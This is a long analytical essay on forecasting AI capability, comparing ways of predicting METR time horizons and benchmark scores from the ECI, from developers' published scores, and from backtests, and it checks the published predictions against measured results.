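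The dispute is mostly about the anchor, because changing the definition moves every model in the same direction. The choice still affects when a trend reaches a given task length. On Moss's linear path, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 under the first definition and in October 2030 under the second.

The shape of the success curve seems to matter less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's method with one that assumes each extra minute a task takes a human cuts a model's chance of success by the same proportion. On a set of mathematical programming problems, both methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The horizons could still differ by a factor of two or three, which is four to seven months of growth at METR's rate since 2023.

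### Whether equal steps are needed

Gregory Lewis's objection applies to every curve in this section. His premise is that a claim about the speed of progress needs a scale with equal steps, like a thermometer's. "Exponential" and "S-shaped" describe how a number changes, and stretching the scale can turn one into the other.

His second premise is that a test measures capability only indirectly, because a score reflects skill at the test, which in turn reflects the ability people care about. If both relationships are weak, the size of the gap between two scores means little. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would call the first person 50% better.

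Third, the size of each step on current scales comes from assumptions. The ECI uses a logistic curve to turn scores into distances. Before adjustment for the benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well but give different distances. The time horizon has a real unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that minutes measure capability. By METR's figures, the time horizon rose by more minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than in all earlier progress combined.

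Finally, the tests change along with the models. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards focus on maths, coding and long chains of reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strongest. Lewis estimates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's longer tasks may also separate models more sharply than its shortest ones. Lewis suggests that this sharper separation could explain why the ECI and the time horizon both seemed to speed up in 2024, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence of faster progress.

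He concludes that nobody can say whether AI capability itself is growing exponentially. That seems right, but estimating a test score only requires the relation between release date and score to stay stable from the anchor to the present. A reader can extrapolate the time horizon on a logarithmic scale and convert the result back to hours without deciding whether each doubling is an equal gain in ability.

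Moss's quadratic path would become a straight line on a scale with its upper part compressed, so choosing a scale and choosing a curve are the same decision. Past data can't show which version is real, but we can compare how well each one predicts later results.

Lewis considers the choice of logistic curve a minor problem for the ECI's broad trend. When he replaced the values with ranks, the two correlated at about 0.97. The changing tests are a more serious problem, though a false speed-up in 2024 would have little effect on an estimate that starts from August 2025.

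His argument is a much bigger problem for comparisons of speed. METR found that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast by comparing points gained low on the company's index with points gained higher up. If each of the higher points took a third less real improvement, the true speed-up would be about 1.3 times.

### Ceilings and restarted indexes

A rising straight line fitted to percentage scores eventually predicts a score above 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's reported score rose by 42 points, to 74.9%, in the fifteen months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another sixteen months at the same pace would bring the best model to 120% in December 2026.

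Using the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, avoids the impossible result. GPT-4o solved about one task for every two it failed, and GPT-5 solved three for every one it failed, so the odds rose sixfold. If the odds kept growing at the same rate, they would reach about 21 to 1 in December, which is a score of 95%. This calculation only illustrates the method, because the test conditions also changed.

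The new figure depends on the highest possible score. If a faulty marking script rejected correct answers on one task in ten, that maximum would be 90%, and the same calculation would give 88%. Near that maximum, we may learn little about the model even from a quite accurate estimate of its score.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects to calling charts of benchmark scores exponential, because the scores follow a logistic curve, which slows down and levels off at a finite limit. This is correct for the percentage score. But that score has to flatten as it approaches 100%, even if the models' ability keeps rising at the same rate, so flattening scores are poor evidence that progress is slowing.

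An index that averages several benchmarks can fall while models improve. The top score on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, was 69 in August 2025 and 61 by mid-2026, although OpenAI, for example, had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in that time. The score fell because the company had replaced benchmarks that models had nearly maxed out with harder ones. Someone who extended a line through the two top scores would predict that the best models will keep getting worse.

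The usual remedy comes from school exams, where examiners repeat some questions from year to year to link the results. With AI, models scored under both versions can provide the link. For example, if the leader from August 2025 scored 45 under the new version, the frontier would have gained 16 points rather than lost 8. A reliable link needs more than one such model, because harder tests don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

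The ECI already links benchmarks in this way, so a low score on a hard new test is mainly evidence that the test is hard. Epoch AI has also changed the ECI's units. GPT-5 was at 2.7 on the first scale and is at 150 on the current one.

Mixing results from different versions of a task set can produce a growth rate that looks reasonable but is wrong. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes on METR's old tasks, and Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new ones. Together those figures imply a doubling time of 89 days. Using GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks, 214 minutes, the doubling time is 188 days.

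## Predicting an untested model's result from its other scores

Developers usually publish several benchmark scores with a new model, and an analyst can use them to estimate its result on a test it hasn't taken. Unlike a calendar trend, which uses only the model's release date, this method accounts for whether the model is strong or weak for its date. It needs no growth rate, but it assumes that the published benchmarks and the test being predicted measure much the same ability.

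### One scale for models and tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this with one equation:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets a model solve many more of them.

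Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a medium one, while a new model scores 80% on the medium test and 20% on a hard one. If all three slopes are 1, the medium test puts the new model 2.2 units above the old one. The equation then predicts the two missing scores, 99% for the new model on the easy test and 3% for the old model on the hard one.

In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a single shared model isn't enough to link two tests. The researchers took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. They set the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI uses the same method with different units, and Epoch AI now computes it from 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

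The equation can predict a model's score on any benchmark in the collection. R², the share of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, where 1 is a perfect fit. These figures overstate how well the equation predicts new scores, because the program used the same scores to set the capabilities.

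### From capability to time horizon

To predict a time horizon, which isn't a percentage, the researchers added a regression. They took the models that Kwa and colleagues had tested, chose about 60% at random, and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. On the other 40%, the line had an R² of 0.85. Written without logarithms, it is:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

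GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, for which the formula gives 3.8 minutes, close to METR's figure of about 4. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it gives 181 minutes, compared with METR's original 137. For Claude Opus 4, at 2.26, it gives 43 minutes, while METR's figure at the time was 80, according to *tdko's Shortform*.

Single benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less accurately. Across the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than assigning every model the average horizon. FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

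### Five points per doubling

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives the rule of thumb that about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models in METR's sample. The two models that fix the ECI's scale roughly fit this rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, has an 80% horizon of 1.7 minutes, and GPT-5, at 150, has one of 38 minutes. That is 4.5 doublings in 20 points, or one every 4.5 points.

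A reader can therefore start from a model that METR has tested:

new horizon = known horizon × 2^(difference in ECI points / 5)

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, has an ECI of 154. That is 4 points above GPT-5, which corresponds to 0.8 doublings of the time horizon, so its 80% horizon should be about 67 minutes. METR measured 54 minutes. The uncertainty in the ECI score matters more than this 13-minute error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4 points, which converts to a horizon of 47 to 122 minutes.

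The same rule converts the index's yearly growth into a doubling time. At 14 points a year, the five points that correspond to one doubling take 0.36 years, or 130 days. METR's direct fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

This match is weak evidence for either number, because the two aren't independent. The figure of five ECI points per doubling is the rise in the ECI divided by the number of doublings in METR's horizon for the same models. Dividing it by the yearly rise in the ECI cancels the ECI and leaves the time per doubling in METR's own data, so the two calculations should agree whenever they cover the same models and dates.

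The ECI's rate of 14 points a year and the 131-day doubling time don't quite cover the same dates, so the match is also partly luck. The ECI rate starts in September 2024, and METR's fit from 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days. If the horizon doubled every 89 days while the ECI rose by 14 points a year, each doubling took only 3.4 points, and the rule of thumb understates how fast recent horizons have grown.

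The ECI also includes METR's time horizon as one of its 59 benchmarks. A tested model's ECI therefore partly reflects its horizon, so the relation between the two will look a little tighter for past models than for a new one. The ECI of a model that METR hasn't tested comes entirely from other benchmarks, so it does add independent information.

### Predictions made before the measurement

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict the time horizons of three new models. Mordi reports predictions of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2025) repeated them on 14 December, five days before METR published its first result for any of the three models.

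*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 7 April 2026) fits METR's horizons to scores that developers reported themselves, and predicts that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours. It also cites a February forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on the same day. That forecast added newer benchmarks to the ECI's method and fitted the horizons of eight recent models, giving the most capable ones the most weight. The forecaster then adjusted the results by judgement.

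*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistician who has consulted for both METR and Epoch AI, used the AECI to predict time horizons for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had published the AECI only as a chart, so the statistician read the values off the plot. The predictions also came before METR's result for Mythos Preview.

The table compares these predictions with the results on METR's page, using figures from after its correction of March 2026 where one applies.

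| Model and success rate | Basis of the prediction | Predicted | Measured | Result published | Predicted ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | ECI | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 19 December 2025 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 50% | ECI | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 3 February 2026 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, 50% | ECI | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 4 February 2026 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | Extended ECI and judgement | 8.7 hours | 12 hours | 20 February 2026 | 0.7 |
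| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | Extended ECI and judgement | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours | 20 February 2026 | 1.4 |
| Mythos Preview, 50% | Developers' scores | 16 hours | above 16 hours | 8 May 2026 | unclear |
| Mythos Preview, 50% | AECI | 40.3 hours | above 16 hours | 8 May 2026 | unclear |
| Mythos Preview, 80% | Developers' scores | 2.7 hours | 3.1 hours | 8 May 2026 | 0.9 |
| Mythos Preview, 80% | AECI | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 8 May 2026 | 1.8 |
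| Claude Opus 4.7, 50% | AECI | 18.8 hours | no result in the May update | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 80% | AECI | 2.6 hours | no result in the May update | | |

Every prediction that can be checked was within a factor of two. This is accurate enough to tell a 2025 model from a 2023 model, but not to rank models released within weeks of each other. In December, Epoch AI expected Gemini 3 Pro to have the longest horizon of the three, but it had the shortest. In February, the forecaster expected Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to have nearly equal horizons, but Opus 4.6's was twice as long as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

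Some of the error comes from METR's measurements. Five of the predictions for 50% horizons can be checked, and four of them fall within METR's 95% intervals. The exception is the prediction of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, which is just below the interval's lower limit of 2.7 hours. The interval METR first published for Opus 4.5 was wide enough to contain that prediction too (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an upper limit of over 20 hours).

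METR also changed its tasks in January, between Epoch AI's predictions and two of the three results. Because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks, a prediction based on the old ones should tend to be too low. The change may explain much of the error for GPT-5.2, but the overestimate for Gemini 3 Pro would probably have been even larger on the old tasks. The change doesn't explain the error for Opus 4.5, because METR measured that model's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks.

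Extrapolating from release dates alone would have done slightly better in December. Extending GPT-5's original time horizon of 137 minutes using the 207-day doubling time from METR's 2025 paper gives 3.2 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.3 for Opus 4.5 and 3.5 for GPT-5.2. The first two are closer to the measured values than Epoch AI's predictions, and the third is the same as Epoch AI's. Using benchmark scores did not visibly improve the predictions, but three models are too few to choose a method by, and this comparison was made in hindsight.

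### Strengths that differ by developer

A single capability number can't show that a model is good at code but poor at images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude models scored higher than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests images as well as text. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The paper also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that a second number, which he called "Claudiness", captures much of what the first misses.

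METR's tasks are mostly software work, so time horizons predicted from the ECI should be too high for Gemini models and too low for Claude models, as they were in December. An earlier sign of this was METR's result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a horizon of only 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for OpenAI's o3. tdko found the result worse than expected, given how good the model was otherwise.

One remedy is to start from the measured result for the same developer's previous model and use the other scores only to estimate the improvement. Donahue's fitted line gives about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR measured 12. The 16 hours for Mythos Preview also comes from the line, so Donahue's "33% increase" over Opus 4.6 compares a fitted value with a measured one. The increase along the line is about 80%. If Mythos Preview were above the line by the same proportion as Opus 4.6, its horizon would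 be about 22 hours.

A developer's past record can also mislead. In the February fit, Anthropic's earlier models had fallen slightly short of their predicted horizons, and several of OpenAI's had exceeded theirs. Partly because of that record, the forecaster moved the predictions for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex closer together, although the unadjusted fit put Opus 4.6 well ahead. The adjustment turned out to be a mistake.

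### Few shared tests and selected scores

The February forecast had four usable scores for Opus 4.6 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two models had only one test in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65%. The fit still put Opus 4.6 ahead because that model had done very well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the fit estimated to be the hardest benchmark.

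Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added them to the fit, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, rose. This changed how much the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex counted, though the scores themselves stayed the same. Opus 4.6 lost credit for its best result, and GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with a predicted 11 hours.

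The forecaster added this revision on 20 February, the day METR published its results for both models, so it can't count as a prediction made clearly in advance. The revision also reversed a correct ordering of the two models.

New benchmarks are especially prone to this problem. Most models score close to zero on them, where the logistic curve is nearly flat, so a low score gives little information about how hard the test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The method then overestimates the ability of the first model to do well on one, until other models catch up.

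Developers also decide which scores to publish, and they have good reason to leave out the weak ones. Donahue cites earlier work that compared 180 pairs of scores and found that developers' figures were on average 1.13 percentage points higher than independent ones. The effect of a gap that size depends on how high the score is. In the ECI's equation, the step from 92.8% to 93.9%, which is Mythos Preview's score on SWE-bench Verified, counts four times as much as the step from 50% to 51.1%.

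Training a model for popular benchmarks causes a related error, because it can raise the scores that go into the index without helping as much on tasks that METR keeps private.

Even honest scores may come from different set-ups. Epoch AI calculates the ECI from a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, while METR chooses its own tools and settings. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.3-Codex came from its highest effort setting, but METR had tested GPT-5.2 one level lower. If an analyst trains the regression on one kind of score and applies it to another, the difference between them will throw off the prediction. Donahue found that developers' own scores put models about 6 to 11 points higher than independent scores did. At the top of Donahue's scale, the horizon doubles about every 11 points, so mixing developers' and independent scores could change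 a predicted horizon by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

### Beyond the measured range

People usually most want to know about the newest model, whose scores tend to exceed those of every model in the fit. Mythos Preview beat the previous maximum on all six benchmarks that Donahue could use separately, and the predictions ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours depending on which one was used. Anthropic cautioned that few benchmarks were hard enough to determine the model's place on its index.

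METR's test had also reached its limit, because 40.3 hours is far above the 16 hours it can measure reliably. The statistician had pointed this out in advance and named the 80% horizon as the figure to check. The measured 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, well below the predicted 5.5 hours.

*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same statistician, offers an explanation. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March, while Anthropic's index described the version launched on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cyber tasks, so a gap on software tasks is plausible.

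The gap between the two versions would have to be large, however. The prediction was 0.8 doublings too high, or about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate, and the versions were only a month or two apart. The explanation also counts against Donahue's prediction of 2.7 hours, which used scores for the launched version too. If that version was much better than the one METR tested, 2.7 hours was too low for it and came close to METR's result only by luck.

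The choice of benchmarks changed the predictions again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calculated the new model's index value from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the other models' values shifted slightly, apparently for the same reason. When the statistician redid the fit, the horizon estimates fell by about a sixth without any new result from METR, from 40.3 to 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview and from 18.8 to 15.4 hours for Opus 4.7. The estimate for Opus 4.8 was 20 hours.

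Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models comes from the same index. Naam included it in an article that appears to date from the day METR published its November update, so Todd probably made the estimate before seeing the result. The work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is at or just above the top of Todd's range.

The agreement looks weaker when compared with the earlier conversions. If Todd's range is for a 50% success rate, it is no higher than the 34 to 40 hours that the index implied for Mythos Preview in the spring. The best models would then have made almost no progress in about seven months, which is hard to believe. One of the conversions was probably wrong, or the available models didn't include the strongest ones. If the range is for an 80% success rate, the horizon would have grown at least fivefold since April, with a doubling time of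 three months or less. A work week at 50% would then be far too low to agree with it.

### What a high R² leaves out

Most of these predictions came from fits with an R² above 0.9, which sounds as though little could go wrong. But R² compares the errors with the spread of the data, and the spread here is enormous. The horizons of the 19 models in Donahue's fit run from 4 minutes to 12 hours, with a standard deviation of 2.4 doublings. Mordi gives an R² of 0.92 for Epoch AI's fit, which leaves 8% of the variance unexplained. With a similar spread of models, the typical error would be:

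2.4 × √0.08 ≈ 0.7 doublings

That is a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI's predictions in December were wrong by factors of 1.3, 1.7 and 1.9, so they were about as accurate as an R² of 0.92 would suggest. The three measured horizons were within a factor of 1.6 of each other, so predicting their order correctly with errors of that size would have taken some luck.

Most of a fit's R² comes from separating GPT-4 from GPT-5, which almost any measure of progress can do. Two quantities that both rise over the years will correlate strongly even if one predicts the other poorly among models of the same age.

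A high R² also does not identify the right curve. Donahue fitted six curves to the same 19 models and used each to predict Mythos Preview's 50% horizon.

| Curve | R² on past models | Prediction for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.906 | 10.1 hours |
| Straight line on a logarithmic scale | 0.946 | 15.9 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 27.1 hours |
| S-curve | 0.970 | 11.8 hours |
| Two joined straight lines | 0.972 | 16.8 hours |
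| Cubic | 0.978 | 7.7 hours |

The cubic has the highest R² but the least believable prediction, since METR had already measured 12 hours for the weaker Opus 4.6. The cubic's extra parameters let it fit the old points more closely but also make it bend downwards just past the last point.

Testing the fit on held-out models helps, but less than it seems to. Donahue removed one model at a time and predicted it from the others. With only the more recent models, the median error was 9 to 11%. Most of those models had others on both sides, so the fit only had to interpolate, while the newest model has neighbours on one side only. The random split in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the same weakness, because it can use later models to predict earlier ones. When Donahue repeated a split of that kind 1,000 times on all 19 models, the straight-line fit's predictions for Mythos Preview mostly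 fell between 12.4 and 23.4 hours.

The fit between the AECI and the 50% horizon had the highest R², above 0.99. The fit is close partly because using one company's models removes differences between developers, but this also leaves fewer models to fit. The 50% prediction for Mythos Preview was too high for METR to check, and the 80% prediction from the same index was off by a factor of 1.8.

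## Backtests on past models

Only seven of the predictions made before METR's measurements can be checked, which is too few to judge a method. Backtests supply more cases because an analyst can pick a past date, hide all later results, and score the method on how well it predicts them.

### Why the data must be split by date

A random split tests an easier task than forecasting. Suppose two models came out a year apart, and each one's score on some index has a typical error of 2 points. Averaging the two scores to estimate a model released midway between them reduces the typical error to 1.4 points. If the model came out a year after the newer one, the estimate is the newer score plus the whole difference between the two, and the typical error rises to 4.5 points. Models held out at random mostly fall between other models by release date, as they did in Donahue's checks.

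The example assumes a straight trend. If the trend bends, a random split hides that too, because some models from after the bend stay in the data.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested a program that fills in missing benchmark scores from known ones, using public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks. When they hid scores at random, its median error was 4.6 percentage points. They then predicted scores for 27 models, using only scores from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

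Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each known score as a prediction with zero error, which is why the last figure makes predicting new models look easier than filling random gaps. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of its errors are zero by definition, and only a quarter of the real predictions are as accurate as the reported median. This scoring hardly affects the figure for one known score, which is twice the error of the random split, though the program also had less data.

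### Six routes to a score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed backtest of this kind, building on two studies from 2024. Owen had found that training compute predicts a model's average score over many tasks much better than its score on any one task. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had found that a single number explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict how well the best models would perform, rather than average ones, using information that developers still publish.

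One backtest used 38 open-weight models and six benchmarks covering following instructions, mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. The models were sorted by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was then tested with what statisticians call an expanding window. It was fitted to the oldest group and tested on the next, then fitted to the two oldest and tested on the third, and finally fitted to the three oldest and tested on the newest.

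The direct routes go straight from release date or training compute to a score:

score = logistic(a × date + b)

The other four routes first estimate a general measure of capability, and then convert it into a score:

capability = c × date + d

score = logistic(e × capability + f)

One such measure is the first principal component, a weighted average of benchmark scores with weights that capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Pimpale and colleagues calculated it without the benchmark they were predicting. The other measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the capability line only to models that set a record, but they used all models to fit the conversion from capability to benchmark scores.

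The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on record-setting models in the test groups, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of about 0.09 means when the method predicts 60%, the actual score will be between 51% and 69% about two thirds of the time, and between 42% and 78% about 95% of the time. OpenAI's score on SWE-bench Verified rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5 at a pace that would add nine points in about three months around the 60% mark.

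The route from compute through Elo was the worst by far, although a straight line fits compute and Elo with an R² above 0.91.

### How much the backtest shows

The results don't include the natural baseline, a forecast of no progress, but the paper lists every model's scores, which allow a rough calculation. A forecaster who assumed at each cutoff that nobody would beat the best score so far would have had an error of 0.06 to 0.10 on the later records, depending on how the errors are averaged. That is about as good as the best of the six routes.

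The test periods were too short for growth to matter much, so this doesn't make "no progress" a sensible assumption for a year-old result. All three periods fall between early 2024 and September 2024, and Pimpale and colleagues say that some were as short as two months, so they had little evidence about longer forecasts.

The number of independent cases is also small. After the oldest group, the listed scores contain about 16 records, set by only eight models, so a difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be luck. Groups without a new record didn't count, so methods weren't penalized for predicting progress that didn't happen. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, no model in the list set a record after January 2024.

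Some of the scores are suspect as well. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the newest and largest models, has a score of 1% on the mathematics benchmark, while its predecessor has 38%. The marking program probably couldn't read the newer model's answers. Because 1% isn't a record, the model was left out of that part of the test.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026) ran a much larger test on the same six benchmarks, with thousands of open-weight models. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, then checked whether 98% of the models in the next period also stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the old limit more often than the expected 2%.

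The good result covers only neighbouring periods, most of them three months long. Over the whole data set, from 2022 to 2026, the estimated limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge that was one of the four stable benchmarks. Part of the rise is explained by developers training later models of the same size with more compute. Still, a limit that looks steady from one quarter to the next can change a lot in a few years.

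*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how error grows with the age of an evaluation. It uses a model's score on one month's problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new problems, to predict the same model's score on a later month's problems. The average error rose from 8.2 percentage points when the months were adjacent to 18.7 when they were a year apart. The models didn't change, so this error comes on top of any error in the growth rate. One possible cause is that some models had seen the older problems in training.

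### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also published real forecasts, which are a better test than their backtest. In February 2025 they predicted the best scores in January 2026 on three tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. They used the route from date through Elo because the newest commercial models often lacked the benchmark scores needed for the route through the principal component, which had done slightly better in the backtest.

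They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges. The lower one assumed a simple set-up with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The higher one assumed the best set-up anyone had published.

| Test and set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Best reported result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 77% | −23 points |
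| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 81% | +6 points |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | no comparable result | |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 89%, on 35 of the 40 challenges | −23 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no comparable result | |

The best SWE-bench score at that date was 80.9%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmarks* attributes the figure to Anthropic's documentation, and the dated list in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on There's An AI For That, shows no higher score before April 2026.

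The result for a simple set-up, 76.8% for Opus 4.5 with only a command line, comes from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists 77.8% for a similarly minimal set-up, so the figure is probably about right. The run took place in February, but the model was already available in January.

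The SWE-bench forecasts missed in opposite directions because the gap in scores between the two set-ups nearly closed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with the simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a separate trend line to each set-up, and their forecasts for 2026 were 33 points apart. The actual gap for Opus 4.5 was about 4 points. Newer models themselves do much of the planning and checking that outside software used to do.

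Part of the 23-point miss comes from a change in test conditions. The February run used a high reasoning setting, while the simple forecast assumed no extra computing power for reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

The simple forecast was also too late, predicting that models would reach 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a minimal set of tools by 1 September 2026, at least sixteen months before the forecast date. The forecast for the best set-up was much closer, predicting 90% around March 2026 with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April, although that model was not generally available.

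The evidence from Cybench is weaker. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 89% of single attempts, averaged over 30 trials per challenge. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges. If Opus 4.5 had failed the other five, its score would still have been 78%, 12 points above the higher forecast. However, AI World describes a near-perfect Cybench result for Claude Opus 4.6 as success within 30 attempts. If the 89% also allows 30 attempts, it can't be compared with the forecast.

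According to the same page, Anthropic described Cybench as saturated in its documentation for Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. The higher forecast did not reach 90% until December, so it was probably too low whichever way Anthropic counted attempts.

RE-Bench measures research engineering in machine learning, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert. The forecast of 0.73 has not been checked because there is no comparable score from January 2026. The forecast for when a model would reach 1 had a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

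The backtest had suggested a typical error of about 9 points for this method. One of the three errors that can be calculated was smaller, and the other two were about two and a half times as large. The forecasts covered eleven months, compared with two or three in the backtest, which included no agent tasks or reasoning models.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

A later audit makes the 6-point error on SWE-bench hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

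That percentage corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The forecast of 87% would have been unreachable, and Opus 4.5 would have solved nearly every solvable problem. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a maximum of 100%, so their error would be due more to the benchmark's unsolvable problems than to misjudging the pace of progress.

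But 84% can't be a firm limit, because later models scored far above it. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones, unless someone had repaired the tests by then. Some faulty tests may reject only certain correct solutions, so a model could still pass them. A model may also have remembered the original fix from its training data, in which case its score overstates its ability.

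Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and nobody has measured how much each affected the 80.9%, so the result doesn't show whether models improved faster or slower than the forecast assumed. The 23-point error for the simple set-up is more reliable because it is larger than faulty tests could explain. Correcting for those tests would raise the actual score and make the error larger, though correcting for memorised answers could make it smaller.

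### A forecast from just before reasoning models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a backtest that forecasts further ahead. The researchers extrapolated the trend in the best models' capability from autumn 2024 (they give the cutoff as both September and October) and compared it with the models of the following year. The extrapolation slightly underestimated progress. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

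The researchers chose that date to test the method at the worst possible moment. The result is encouraging if "slightly" is still accurate after conversion to a more familiar measure, which is doubtful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the paper's capability scale in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025. The paper puts growth at 0.352 units a year before spring 2024 and at 0.55 over its full period, which includes the later models.

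| Assumed growth per year | Estimate for August 2025 | Shortfall | Same shortfall as a time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.352 units | 2.21 | 0.44 | 5 times too short |
| 0.55 units | 2.43 | 0.22 | 2.2 times too short |

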